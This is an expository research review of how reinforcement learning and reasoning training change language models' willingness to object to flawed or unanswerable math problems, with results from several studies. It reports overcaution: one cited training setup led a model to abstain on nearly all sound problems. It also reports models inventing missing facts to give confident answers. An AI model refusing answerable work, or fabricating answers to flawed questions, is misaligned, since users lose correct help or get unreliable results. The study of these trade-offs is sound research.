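In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) measured how often four models refused to answer flawed problems before and after RL on about 40,000 solvable competition mathematics problems. The models were Qwen2.5-7B, its instruction-tuned version, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the math-specialised base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

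The team's tests used 600 flawed word problems from the existing UMWP collection, 1,032 unanswerable factual questions, and 246 flawed competition problems from their own collection, Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM). In one original problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers starting from 1. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17, so the erased number must be 7. The flawed version doesn't give the starting number. After RL on solvable problems, a model assumed the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

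Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30 percent of the UMWP problems before training and 8 percent afterwards. The other three models' refusal rates also fell, and after training none of the four refused more than 8 percent of the flawed problems in either mathematics test. Most of the models' rates could not fall far, since they averaged between roughly 0 and 20 percent before training.

Song and colleagues attribute the decline to rewards that favour definite answers, and suggest that refusals may be too rare in training or go unrewarded. Their experiment supports this explanation. When they replaced 10 percent of the training problems with flawed ones and rewarded refusal on those, Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on UMWP after training was 81 percent, compared with 1 percent without these changes. The model and training method were the same, so the difference came from the changed problems and rewards.

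However, the test measures a narrow kind of objection. Every prompt invited the model to write "I don't know" in the box for the final answer, and only that phrase counted as a refusal. A response that explained the flaw but put something else in the box counted as a failure. If the prompts in ordinary training included the same invitation, the models also had thousands of chances to learn that writing "I don't know" was never rewarded. RL without the invitation might suppress refusals less.

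The math-specialised model learned little from the new rewards when 10 percent of its training problems were flawed, refusing only 4 percent of the UMWP problems. It learned to refuse only when the share was 30 percent or more. One possible reason is that RL can reinforce only responses that a model sometimes produces. If a model refuses once in 1,000 responses and writes 32 responses per problem, about 97 percent of problems yield no refusal to reward. Lack of instruction tuning can't be the whole reason, because Qwen2.5-7B was also a base model and did learn to refuse. Mathematical pretraining or small size could be responsible, but the experiment doesn't separate them.

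### Reasoning training also lowers abstention

For AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues collected more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. They compared two reasoning models, R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1-32B, with the instruction-tuned models Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B. The reasoning models' abstention recall was 24 percent lower on average.

It was also lower in mathematics and science, the subjects where reasoning training usually helps most. The team used UMWP and three datasets they made from standard tests by deleting everything before the final question. Cutting the problem about Zaid's salary this way would leave only the question of how much money he had left. Even with flaws this large, the reasoning models often invented the missing facts.

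Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens helped it solve more of the sound problems, but its abstention stayed the same on flawed grade-school problems and got worse on UMWP.

The team also tested Tülu 3, whose developers released a version after each stage of training, and compared its abstention recall with that of the base model, Llama 3.1. SFT and the next stage, which trained the model to favour preferred responses over rejected ones, improved abstention in most situations. The last stage, RL on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check, then reduced it, as the incentive explanation would suggest.

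On questions with missing context, however, abstention fell sharply during SFT, before the model received any reward for correct answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the SFT examples included few such questions. A model can therefore become less likely to object just by imitating solutions, so changing only the RL reward might come too late.

### An ability the model does not use

Some models improve so much with a simple prompt that they must already be able to find many flaws. Telling Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to solve problems "with criticism" raised its score on flawed problems from 44 to 67 percent and barely changed its accuracy on sound ones. Ma and colleagues conclude that many models can detect flaws but need "explicit activation". They didn't try this prompt on a math-specialised model. The hints in FaultyMath also had a large effect on two math-specialised models, but that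 result is weaker evidence because there were no sound problems for comparison.

The most useful evidence comes from models that share a base but had different training afterwards. *DeepSeek-R1* lists the base of each distilled model, and three of those bases also have other descendants in the UMP results:

| Base model | Later training | Score on flawed problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Alibaba's mathematical SFT and RL | 0.267 |
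| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SFT on DeepSeek's 800,000 examples | 0.635 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Alibaba's mathematical SFT and RL | 0.343 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | SFT on DeepSeek's 800,000 examples | 0.472 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta's general instruction tuning | 0.218 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT on DeepSeek's 800,000 examples | 0.630 |

R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scores more than twice as high as Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, although they share the same mathematical pretraining. It also scores almost exactly the same as the distilled Llama model, whose base had no mathematical specialisation. These scores show no sign that mathematical pretraining did lasting damage.

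The comparison is also evidence against the idea that training on mathematics permanently removes a model's common sense. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B outscores Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct by similar margins on flawed grade-school problems, which describe everyday situations (0.35), and on flawed MATH problems, which are formal mathematics (0.38).

Mathematical pretraining could still have weakened an ability that later training restored. DeepSeek fine-tuned each model with two or three passes over its examples, which covered tasks such as writing and programming as well as mathematics. That is enough training to teach new behaviour as well as revive old behaviour. The decoding settings also differed. The later training evidently matters a great deal, but the table can't show whether its effect came from the long reasoning, the broader material or something else.

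### Why UMP and AbstentionBench seem to disagree

Reasoning models do best on UMP, but in AbstentionBench reasoning training makes models worse. The results differ partly because the comparisons differ. UMP's overall ranking compares reasoning models with math-specialised models and small general-purpose ones, many of which score very low. AbstentionBench compares each reasoning model with a strong instruction-tuned model of the same size.

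The choice of models isn't a complete explanation, though. On UMP, R1-Distill-Llama-8B scores almost three times as high as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* includes the same two models among six pairs, and finds that abstention lags further behind accuracy on answerable questions in the reasoning models. This result is for the six pairs overall, so the Llama pair could be an exception. The gap can also widen just because a model gets better at answering.

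The benchmarks also reward different responses:

| Response to a flawed problem | UMP | AbstentionBench |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the flaw, corrects it and solves the new problem | Full marks | Usually counts as abstention |
| "I don't know", with no reason | Probably no points | Counts as abstention |
| Voices doubt while reasoning, then gives a plain answer | Possibly some credit | Failure |

The last row matters most for reasoning models because the UMP judge may have read their reasoning, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues normally judged only the final answer. When they included the reasoning as well, the judged text contained more expressions of uncertainty, including on sound questions.

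AbstentionBench may underestimate the models because its software forced them to begin a final answer after 4,000 tokens of reasoning. A model that was still checking whether a problem was flawed might have objected under a higher limit, although the results with different limits suggest that this would not have helped much.

AbstentionBench and UMP also contain different kinds of flaw. Most of the flawed mathematics problems in AbstentionBench lack needed information, while few of those in UMP do. Long reasoning gives a model more chances to find a contradiction, which may appear only after several steps, but missing information is usually visible from the start. In the six-pair study, reasoning models needed at most about the first quarter of their reasoning to identify it. The remaining reasoning gave them more opportunity to assume what was missing.

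R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's results differ widely between tests. It earned 63.5 percent of the points on UMP, but in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* it correctly abstained on only 48 percent of UMWP problems and 21 percent of SUM problems. Scoring the same responses by both methods would show how much of the difference comes from the scoring.

### Doubts are free, objections are not

The reward explanation and the unused-ability explanation are compatible, because rewards can determine which abilities a model uses. In the first RL experiment in *DeepSeek-R1*, the model was free to doubt as it reasoned. Doubting a step can help a model correct its own mistakes on sound problems, but an objection in the final answer could never match the reference answer. This kind of reward encourages a model to doubt while it reasons but still give an answer at the end, much as DeepSeek-R1 did with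 the yarn problem.

DeepSeek-R1 is not a pure example, because its later training also included general tasks and rewards based on human preferences. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) addresses the same mismatch by training a model to judge whether a question is answerable before solving it.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct had a similar reward for correct answers but learned from much shorter solutions. Its training may have removed the habit of objecting without teaching it to doubt, which would fit its low score and the lack of second thoughts in the votes response. This is an inference from its training and behaviour, because nobody has measured how its objections changed from one training stage to the next.

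Mathematical training can't explain every low score, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, also scored low. Some models may never have learned to object to flawed problems.

Testing Qwen2.5 at successive stages of training would help separate the causes. The general base model, the mathematical base model and the finished math model are public. Researchers could give each the same flawed and sound problems, with and without a hint, and add a few worked examples to help the base models follow the task. If detection fell during mathematical pretraining and a hint didn't restore it, the model would probably have lost some of the knowledge it needed. If detection fell only after SFT and RL, and a hint restored it without causing many false alarms, the model would still have the ability but would have learned not to use it.

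## What reduces these failures, and at what cost?

Telling a model that a problem may be flawed takes almost no effort, and on UMP it helped one general-purpose model more than fine-tuning did. Reinforcement learning (RL) that rewards abstention has produced larger gains, but many models trained this way then solve fewer sound problems. Researchers have tried few of these remedies on math-specialised models, and only one of the studies below measured whether its remedy reduced stalls.

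### Asking the model to be critical

Ma and colleagues tested a prompt that instructs the model to solve a problem step by step if it is reasonable, and otherwise to point out and briefly explain what is wrong with it. This gives the model both permission to object and a reason to look for flaws.

| Model | Prompt | Accuracy on sound problems | Score on flawed problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Ordinary | 88.4% | 43.6% |
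| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Critical | 87.0% | 66.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Ordinary | 92.0% | 63.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Critical | 89.9% | 69.5% |

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many problems are flawed. Suppose a remedy adds $g$ points on flawed problems and costs $c$ points on sound ones, and that missing a flaw is as bad as getting a sound problem wrong. The remedy then pays off when the share of flawed problems exceeds

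$$\frac{c}{g+c}$$

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this break-even share is 1.4/(23.3 + 1.4), or about 6 percent. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which started higher and gained less, it is about 24 percent. These figures are rough because a loss of one or two points could be due to chance. A tutoring company that considers a missed flaw worse than a wrong answer would use the prompt at a lower share.

Ma and colleagues point out that the prompted Qwen model outscores the much larger DeepSeek-V3, which gets 59.7 percent. But DeepSeek-V3 did not receive the critical prompt, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size.

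On BrokenMath, Petrov and colleagues told models to check that a statement was correct before trying to prove it. This helped DeepSeek-V3.1 most. It had accepted the most false statements, and the instruction lowered its acceptance rate by 34.1 percentage points, which put it among the best models tested. However, most of the improvement across models came from models silently repairing the false statements.

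### Stopping or steering a model as it writes

Raising the temperature requires no training. When Ma and colleagues varied it for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 0.6 gave the best balance of length and scores. But a higher temperature is only a stopgap, since it doesn't make the model better at finding the next step.

A token limit or a loop detector ends a runaway response but doesn't supply a good one. Forcing the model to answer at that point may turn a stall into blind solving. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* reports this effect for two early-exit methods that other researchers developed for sound problems. Dynasor-CoT repeatedly asks the model for an answer and stops the reasoning after three identical answers in a row. DEER stops the reasoning when the model's confidence passes a threshold. Both methods left fewer responses unfinished and increased correct abstentions, but they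 also increased the share of invented answers. On sound problems, they lowered R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy from 69.7 to about 63 percent.

The study's own method combines early exit with a warning. At the end of each passage of reasoning, often marked by a word such as "wait", a simple classifier uses the model's activations to estimate the probability that the problem is unanswerable. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software cuts the reasoning short and inserts an instruction to make no unstated assumptions and to write "I don't know" if any step depends on missing information.

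The researchers tested the two parts separately. These are the results for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B:

| Intervention | Correct abstention | Invented answer | Unfinished at 10,000 tokens | Accuracy on sound problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1% | 25.0% | 53.9% | 69.7% |
| Early exit only | 43.5% | 35.2% | 21.3% | 70.0% |
| Instruction only | 49.7% | 16.2% | 34.2% | 69.0% |
| Both | 73.9% | 14.8% | 11.3% | 67.3% |

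Early exit alone more than halved the unfinished responses, but about a third of the responses to flawed problems then contained an invented answer. Adding the instruction made both failures rarer. The loss on sound problems was seven out of 284, and the break-even share is under 5 percent. Unfinished responses also fell from 55.3 to 23.4 percent for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 36.3 to 12.3 percent for Qwen3-8B.

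This is the closest any of these studies came to testing a remedy for stalls. It might not work on the votes response, because a long decimal contains no "wait" and no end of a clause, so the classifier might never run. A detector for repeated tokens would easily catch the string of sixes, and the software could then insert the same instruction.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* later tested the method on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, using a prompt that already warned of missing information, and found no improvement. The model abstained on 79.4 percent of unanswerable questions without the method and 79.2 percent with it. With the method, it also abstained on 33.3 percent of answerable questions. The study does not report this rate for the unmodified model, so the method may not have caused all of these abstentions. The test also included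 questions outside mathematics, and its model had less room to improve than those in the original study.

### Having the model check its own work

Petrov and colleagues tried two procedures that spend more computation on each problem. In the first, a model wrote four responses and then chose the best through a knockout tournament of pairwise comparisons. This lowered the share of false statements that Qwen3-4B accepted by 5.4 percentage points and Qwen3-235B's share by 8.6. The reduction could have been much larger, because the four responses often included one that did not accept the false statement, but the models, acting as judges, frequently chose a false proof over an objection.

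In the second procedure, the model repeatedly checked and revised a single solution. Qwen3-4B improved by 12.5 points, to 43.1 percent, and Qwen3-235B improved by 7.6 points. The smaller model did almost as well as it would have if the best of the four responses had always been chosen, and it used a similar amount of computing.

Asking a model how confident it was helped much less. The team collected 16 responses to each statement and selected the one with either the highest or the lowest reported confidence. Choosing Qwen3-235B's least confident response gave the largest reduction, 6.4 points. The other combinations made almost no difference or worsened the results.

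A developer could instead have a separate model screen each problem before the main model sees it. This would separate the decision about whether a solution exists from the pressure to produce one. But a screening model can easily raise too many false alarms. The finance detector in FinExam-10K, for example, flagged more than half of the answerable questions.

### Fine-tuning on flawed problems

The two versions of Ma and colleagues' paper differ on the drawbacks of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In the May 2025 version, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for three passes over about 100 flawed problems and 300 sound ones. The flawed problems came from the grade-school set GSM8K, and the team edited DeepSeek-R1's responses so that they named the flaw concisely. The team included the sound problems to keep the model from objecting to everything. On problems from MATH, the trained model caught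 more flaws, but its accuracy on sound problems "drops noticeably".

The 2026 version reports a much smaller loss for that model:

| Model | Accuracy on sound problems, before and after SFT | Score on flawed problems, before and after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 80.3% → 79.9% | 41.1% → 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 70.9% → 67.6% | 34.9% → 46.3% |

The break-even share is about 4 percent for the larger model and 23 percent for the smaller one. The team accordingly dropped its warning that simple fine-tuning is insufficient and instead called the trade-off "acceptable".

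A different training set may explain the change. In 2025 the model was trained on grade-school problems and tested on harder ones. The 2026 version describes the training problems only as a subset of UMP, so they may have included some from MATH. The test problems were probably similar both times. Before SFT, the two models in the table solved 80.3 and 70.9 percent of the sound test problems, close to their scores on MATH and well below their scores on GSM8K.

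The scoring also changed between versions. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 0.324 on flawed MATH problems in the 2025 results and 0.428 in the 2026 results. This difference of about 10 points is larger than the 8 points the model gained from SFT, so scores before and after training can reasonably be compared only within one version.

The ranking of the remedies changed too. In the 2025 version, SFT brought larger gains than the critical prompt, but in the 2026 results, the prompt raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 23 points and SFT raised it by 8.

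Petrov and colleagues used far more data on Qwen3-4B and gained less. They collected about 15,000 problems, made half of them false, and had the model write more than 30,000 responses. They kept responses that disproved a false statement and recovered the original theorem, along with attempts at unaltered problems. In the final training set, 90 percent of the examples dealt with false statements.

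After training, the model accepted 51.0 percent of the false statements in BrokenMath, down from 55.6 percent. It also solved 37.9 percent of the original problems, up from about 33.5 percent. The training examples were the model's own successful responses, which may be why its other mathematics didn't get worse. But repeated self-checking reduced the same model's errors almost three times as much without any training.

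### Rewarding abstention

RL can teach abstention more strongly. The table compares three models that Song and colleagues trained on sound problems alone with versions that also earned rewards for refusing flawed problems, which made up 10 percent of the training set:

| Model | Refuses flawed word problems | Accuracy on GSM8K | Accuracy on AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
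| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |

On GSM8K, the break-even share is between 2 and 6 percent. The losses on AMC competition problems look larger, but that test has only 40 problems, so a loss of 8 points is about three problems. Training on too many flawed problems does clearly reduce accuracy. When they made up half the training set, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on sound problems fell from about 55 to 45 percent.

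Some of the loss may come from bad training data. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the flawed versions, and two of the researchers reviewed a sample and judged that about 87 percent had the intended flaw. If the rest were solvable, training sometimes rewarded models for refusing problems they could have solved.

Punishing wrong answers is riskier than rewarding refusals on flawed problems. With the heavy penalty for wrong answers in *Honesty Is a Race*, the model abstained on at least 99 percent of new problems, even though none of them was flawed.

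Rewarding abstention also doesn't guarantee that a model will abstain when it detects missing information. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* trained two reasoning models with ordinary RL on problems with missing premises. After training, Qwen3-30B-Thinking detected the missing information in 77.8 percent of such problems and abstained on 63.6 percent, up from 21.1 percent. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B detected it in 64.7 percent and abstained on 52.7 percent.

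The study's own method, Judge-Then-Solve, requires the model to review the given information and label the problem answerable or unanswerable before it starts solving. If it chooses "unanswerable", it must stop reasoning and abstain. SFT teaches this format, and RL then rewards responses that follow it. Models trained this way abstained nearly every time they noticed missing information.

The reward also discourages unnecessary refusals. A correct answer or a justified abstention earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and abstaining on a sound problem costs 1. Let $P$ again be the probability that the problem is flawed and $q$ the model's chance of solving it if it is sound. Leaving aside smaller terms for format and length, abstaining pays when

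$$P > \frac{1+q}{2+q}$$

A weak solver with $q = 0.1$ should therefore abstain only when $P$ is above 0.52. If abstaining on a sound problem carried no penalty, the threshold would be 0.09, and the model could earn points by refusing problems that are merely difficult.

A user who gets only a refusal still doesn't know what to fix. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, partly on Song and colleagues' problems, to refuse first and then either name the missing information or ask for it.

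### Rewarding short reasoning

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, from September 2026, tries to stop models from reasoning on after they have found a gap. A second model reads the chain of thought and finds the first sentence that mentions missing information. If this is sentence $k$ of $n$, the reward is

$$r = 0.5 + 0.5a - 0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n}$$

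where $a$ is 1 if the model correctly answered or abstained and 0 if it did not. If no sentence mentions missing information, the last term is zero. A model that notices a gap in sentence 5, reasons for 15 more sentences and then abstains earns 0.625. If it stops after one more sentence, it earns about 0.92.

The team trained four small reasoning models with this reward. On average, abstention improved by 14.7 percent, accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points, and the reasoning became 44 percent shorter. A simpler penalty on total length shortened the reasoning more but lowered accuracy by 9 points.

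The main benefit of the new efficiency reward seems to be shorter responses. The team also trained the models with a reward for correct behaviour that ignored length. On grade-school mathematics, this simpler reward gave slightly better average results, with 71 percent abstention and 76 percent accuracy, compared with 69 and 73 percent for the efficiency reward. All the prompts warned that information might be missing, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would object without a warning.

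### Practising recovery from mistakes

Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, trained Qwen3-4B to recover from errors in reasoning. They used 500 competition-style problems, none of them flawed. For some, they gave the model a first solution step containing one error, such as a wrong sign or a misapplied rule. The model had to continue from there, and they used RL to reward it only if it reached the correct final answer.

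| Model | Sound problems | Problems with a misleading first step |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | – | 20% |
| Ordinary RL | 41% | 19% |
| RL with some misleading starts | 41% | 24% |

Amjith and colleagues' results are too uncertain to support their conclusions that practice with misleading starts makes a model more robust and that ordinary RL makes it less so. Each test had 100 problems, so the gap between 19 and 24 percent is five problems, with a standard error of almost six, and the harm they attribute to ordinary RL is a difference of one problem.

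Even a clear gain might not carry over to flawed problems. The training teaches a model that a contradiction means it has made a mistake, and that a correct answer exists. On a flawed problem, this could lead the model to overthink, because it would keep looking for an error in its own working.

### Protecting the model's other abilities

Training a model to handle flawed problems is also narrow fine-tuning, so it can damage other abilities. Using reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning may limit the damage, because it often causes less forgetting.

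Developers can also limit how far RL moves a model. A common method is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the trained model's KL divergence from the original. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* includes this penalty in the formula for its efficiency experiments. The trained models kept their performance on five other benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge and logic. The models trained with the simpler rewards did too, so the efficiency reward was probably not the reason. Amjith and colleagues set the penalty to zero because they wanted the model to learn new behaviour, and they tested only mathematics. Neither study compares training with and without the penalty, so its contribution is unknown.

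Another option is to mix general examples into the mathematical training data, so that training corrects unwanted changes as they arise. DeepSeek trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on such a mixture, which may partly explain why it catches more flaws than Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. A small amount of later training can also restore some lost abilities, as it did for the Lean prover that had stopped calling functions.

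Developers can also average the parameters of the models before and after training:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, every parameter lies halfway between its old and new values. Averaging needs no further training, and a developer can try several values of $\alpha$ to look for one that keeps most of the mathematical gain and most of the original abilities. The studies of flawed problems above used other methods, so they don't show whether averaging would make a math-specialised model object to such problems again.

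### Results for math-specialised models

A math-specialised model can evidently learn to abstain without solving fewer sound problems. The strongest evidence comes from Song and colleagues, who trained the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with different shares of flawed problems. When 10 percent of the training problems were flawed, the model learned little. With 30 percent, it refused about 90 percent of unanswerable questions, averaged over three tests, and its average accuracy on sound problems stayed near 49 percent. With 50 percent, refusals rose to about 95 percent but accuracy fell to 43 percent.

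This was a base model, without the SFT and RL Alibaba used to make the finished version. The finished model could be harder to train to abstain, because it has already learned to answer nearly everything, or easier, because it follows instructions better.

The efficiency study's results for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small Microsoft reasoning model built for mathematics, show the risk of training for too long. After 100 training steps, the model solved 92.2 percent of answerable grade-school problems and abstained on 73.7 percent of unanswerable ones. After 200 steps, it abstained on 79.2 percent but solved only 72.9 percent. By the break-even formula, the extra 100 steps would be worthwhile only if more than three quarters of problems were flawed. Qwen3-4B lost a similar amount of accuracy between its early and final versions, and its abstention rate also fell.

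Prompting is less well tested on math-specialised models. The hints in FaultyMath helped two of them, but it is unknown whether the hints worsen performance on sound problems. Ma and colleagues did not try their critical prompt on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the model that stalled on the votes problem.

That model may need two remedies at once. A higher temperature might stop it from repeating sixes, but it would probably still give a blind answer. A critical prompt might make it object to a fraction of a vote, but with greedy decoding it could get stuck repeating sixes before it objects. Testing each remedy alone and both together, on flawed and sound problems, would show whether the combination works and how many correct answers the model loses.
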